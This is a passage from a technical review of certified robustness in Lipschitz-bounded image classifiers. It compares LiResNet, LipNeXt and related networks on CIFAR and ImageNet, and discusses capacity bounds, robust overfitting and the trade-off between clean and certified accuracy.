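| Fixed learned matrix | Conventional residual branch | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| 1-Lipschitz attention | Conventional residual branch | 56.6 | 28.4 |

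LiResNet scored 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on CIFAR-100 with the same depth and width. Replacing the conventional branch with linear residual layers gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, while replacing attention with a fixed matrix gained 6.0 and 5.3.

### Comparisons at equal training time

Two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, so Prach and colleagues also measured memory use and speed. Meunier and colleagues published training times, which also allow a rough comparison.

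On CIFAR-10, convex potential networks had higher certified accuracy for the same training time. The size M network took 40.0 seconds per epoch and had 0.6 points higher certified accuracy than the 20-layer skew orthogonal network, which took 52.2. On CIFAR-100, the 10-layer skew orthogonal network beat even the XL convex potential network, which took almost five times as long per epoch. The efficiency ranking therefore depends on the dataset, even at the same radius.

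These times also don't account for the number of epochs. Meunier and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, Hu and colleagues for 800 on the CIFAR datasets, and Araujo and colleagues for 1,000.

### Why certified networks need more capacity

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note that Lipschitz-bounded networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, doing poorly on the training images as well as on new ones. Ordinary networks of the same size can usually memorize such a dataset. Hu and colleagues cite two theoretical arguments that robustness requires more capacity.

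Bubeck and Sellke proved the first in 2021. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Under fairly general conditions on the data and the model, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, but keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, $nd$ is about 150 million. For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt.

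These numbers are only a rough guide. The theorem leaves out constant factors, and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which lowers the required size. It also covers only models that fit the noise, so a network that leaves mislabelled images unfitted can be smaller. The theorem gives a minimum size and does not guarantee that a larger network will be robust. It also counts parameters without regard to their arrangement, which the LipNeXt sweeps show matters too.

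Leino (2023) argues that a Lipschitz certificate is exact only if the score grows at rate 1 with distance from the decision boundary, so points with the same score must all be the same distance from the boundary. Around a corner, those points form a smooth arc, which a ReLU or MinMax network can only approximate with straight pieces because it is piecewise linear.

Suppose one class occupies the region where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both negative. The simplest 1-Lipschitz score for the other class is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ this score is 1, but the distance to the boundary is 1.41, so the certificate covers only 71% of the true radius. Including $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the maximum makes the score exact at $(1, 1)$ and at least 92% of the true distance everywhere around the corner.

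In higher dimensions, the score can underestimate the distance to a corner by more. If $d$ faces meet at a right-angled corner, the score $\max(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ can fall to $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the true distance, which is 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Closing that gap in all directions would take an enormous number of pieces. A classifier only needs the pieces near real images, so this case overstates the problem, but it shows why a network can have enough capacity to represent a robust boundary but too little to certify it.

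### Robust overfitting

A larger network can also fit the training images so closely that its robustness on them does not carry over to new images, which is called robust overfitting. The table gives accuracies in percent for LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, all at depth 32.

| Width | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
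| 2,048 | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 2,048 | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 2,896 | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to the small dataset. Their explanation fits the last two rows, where a larger network trained with generated images improved at every radius.

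Dataset size does not fully explain this, though. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet the same increase in width raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at all three radii, by 2.8, 1.4 and 0.4 points. CIFAR-100 is harder, so the smaller network probably still underfitted it.

The loss function affects the balance between underfitting and robust overfitting. Hu and colleagues tried a version of EMMA that requires the full margin against every class from the start. Networks trained with it needed weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting, and either change could lead to robust overfitting. Overall, they performed worse than networks trained with EMMA.

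### The cost in clean accuracy

At a fixed radius, larger networks usually improve both clean and certified accuracy. LiResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.9% to 81.2% as depth increased from 6 to 36 blocks, and LipNeXt's clean accuracy on the 400 ImageNet classes rose from 40.5% to 51.7% as width increased. Clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other when the target radius grows.

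| Network, full ImageNet | Trained for | Clean | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 1B | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt, 1B | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |

Moving to radius 1 lowered LiResNet's clean accuracy by 26.8 points and LipNeXt's by 15.7. Greater size therefore seems to reduce this loss, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

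Changing the loss can raise certified accuracy at a given radius while lowering clean accuracy, or the reverse. On CIFAR-100, a LiResNet trained with GloRo's two-part loss had 57.8% clean and 37.3% certified accuracy. Training with EMMA instead raised certified accuracy by half a point, to 37.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, to 54.2%. AOL is a more extreme case. Its 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 is the highest among the networks that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list as trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is 71.6%, about 10 points below the smaller LipNeXt.

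This trade-off is not inherent in the data at small radii. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found that images of different classes in many standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both correct and robust on all of them. But the training images may not contain enough information to find such a classifier.

Robust networks lose more accuracy than ordinary ones as the number of classes grows. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, once for ordinary accuracy and once for certificates at radius 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, and both the clean and the certified accuracy of the robust networks by about 30. They suggest that the robust network has to keep a gap of twice the radius between all regions with different labels, which gets harder as more boundaries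 have to fit in the same space. ImageNet also contains mislabelled photographs and photographs of several objects with only one accepted label, and a larger network would not fix either problem.
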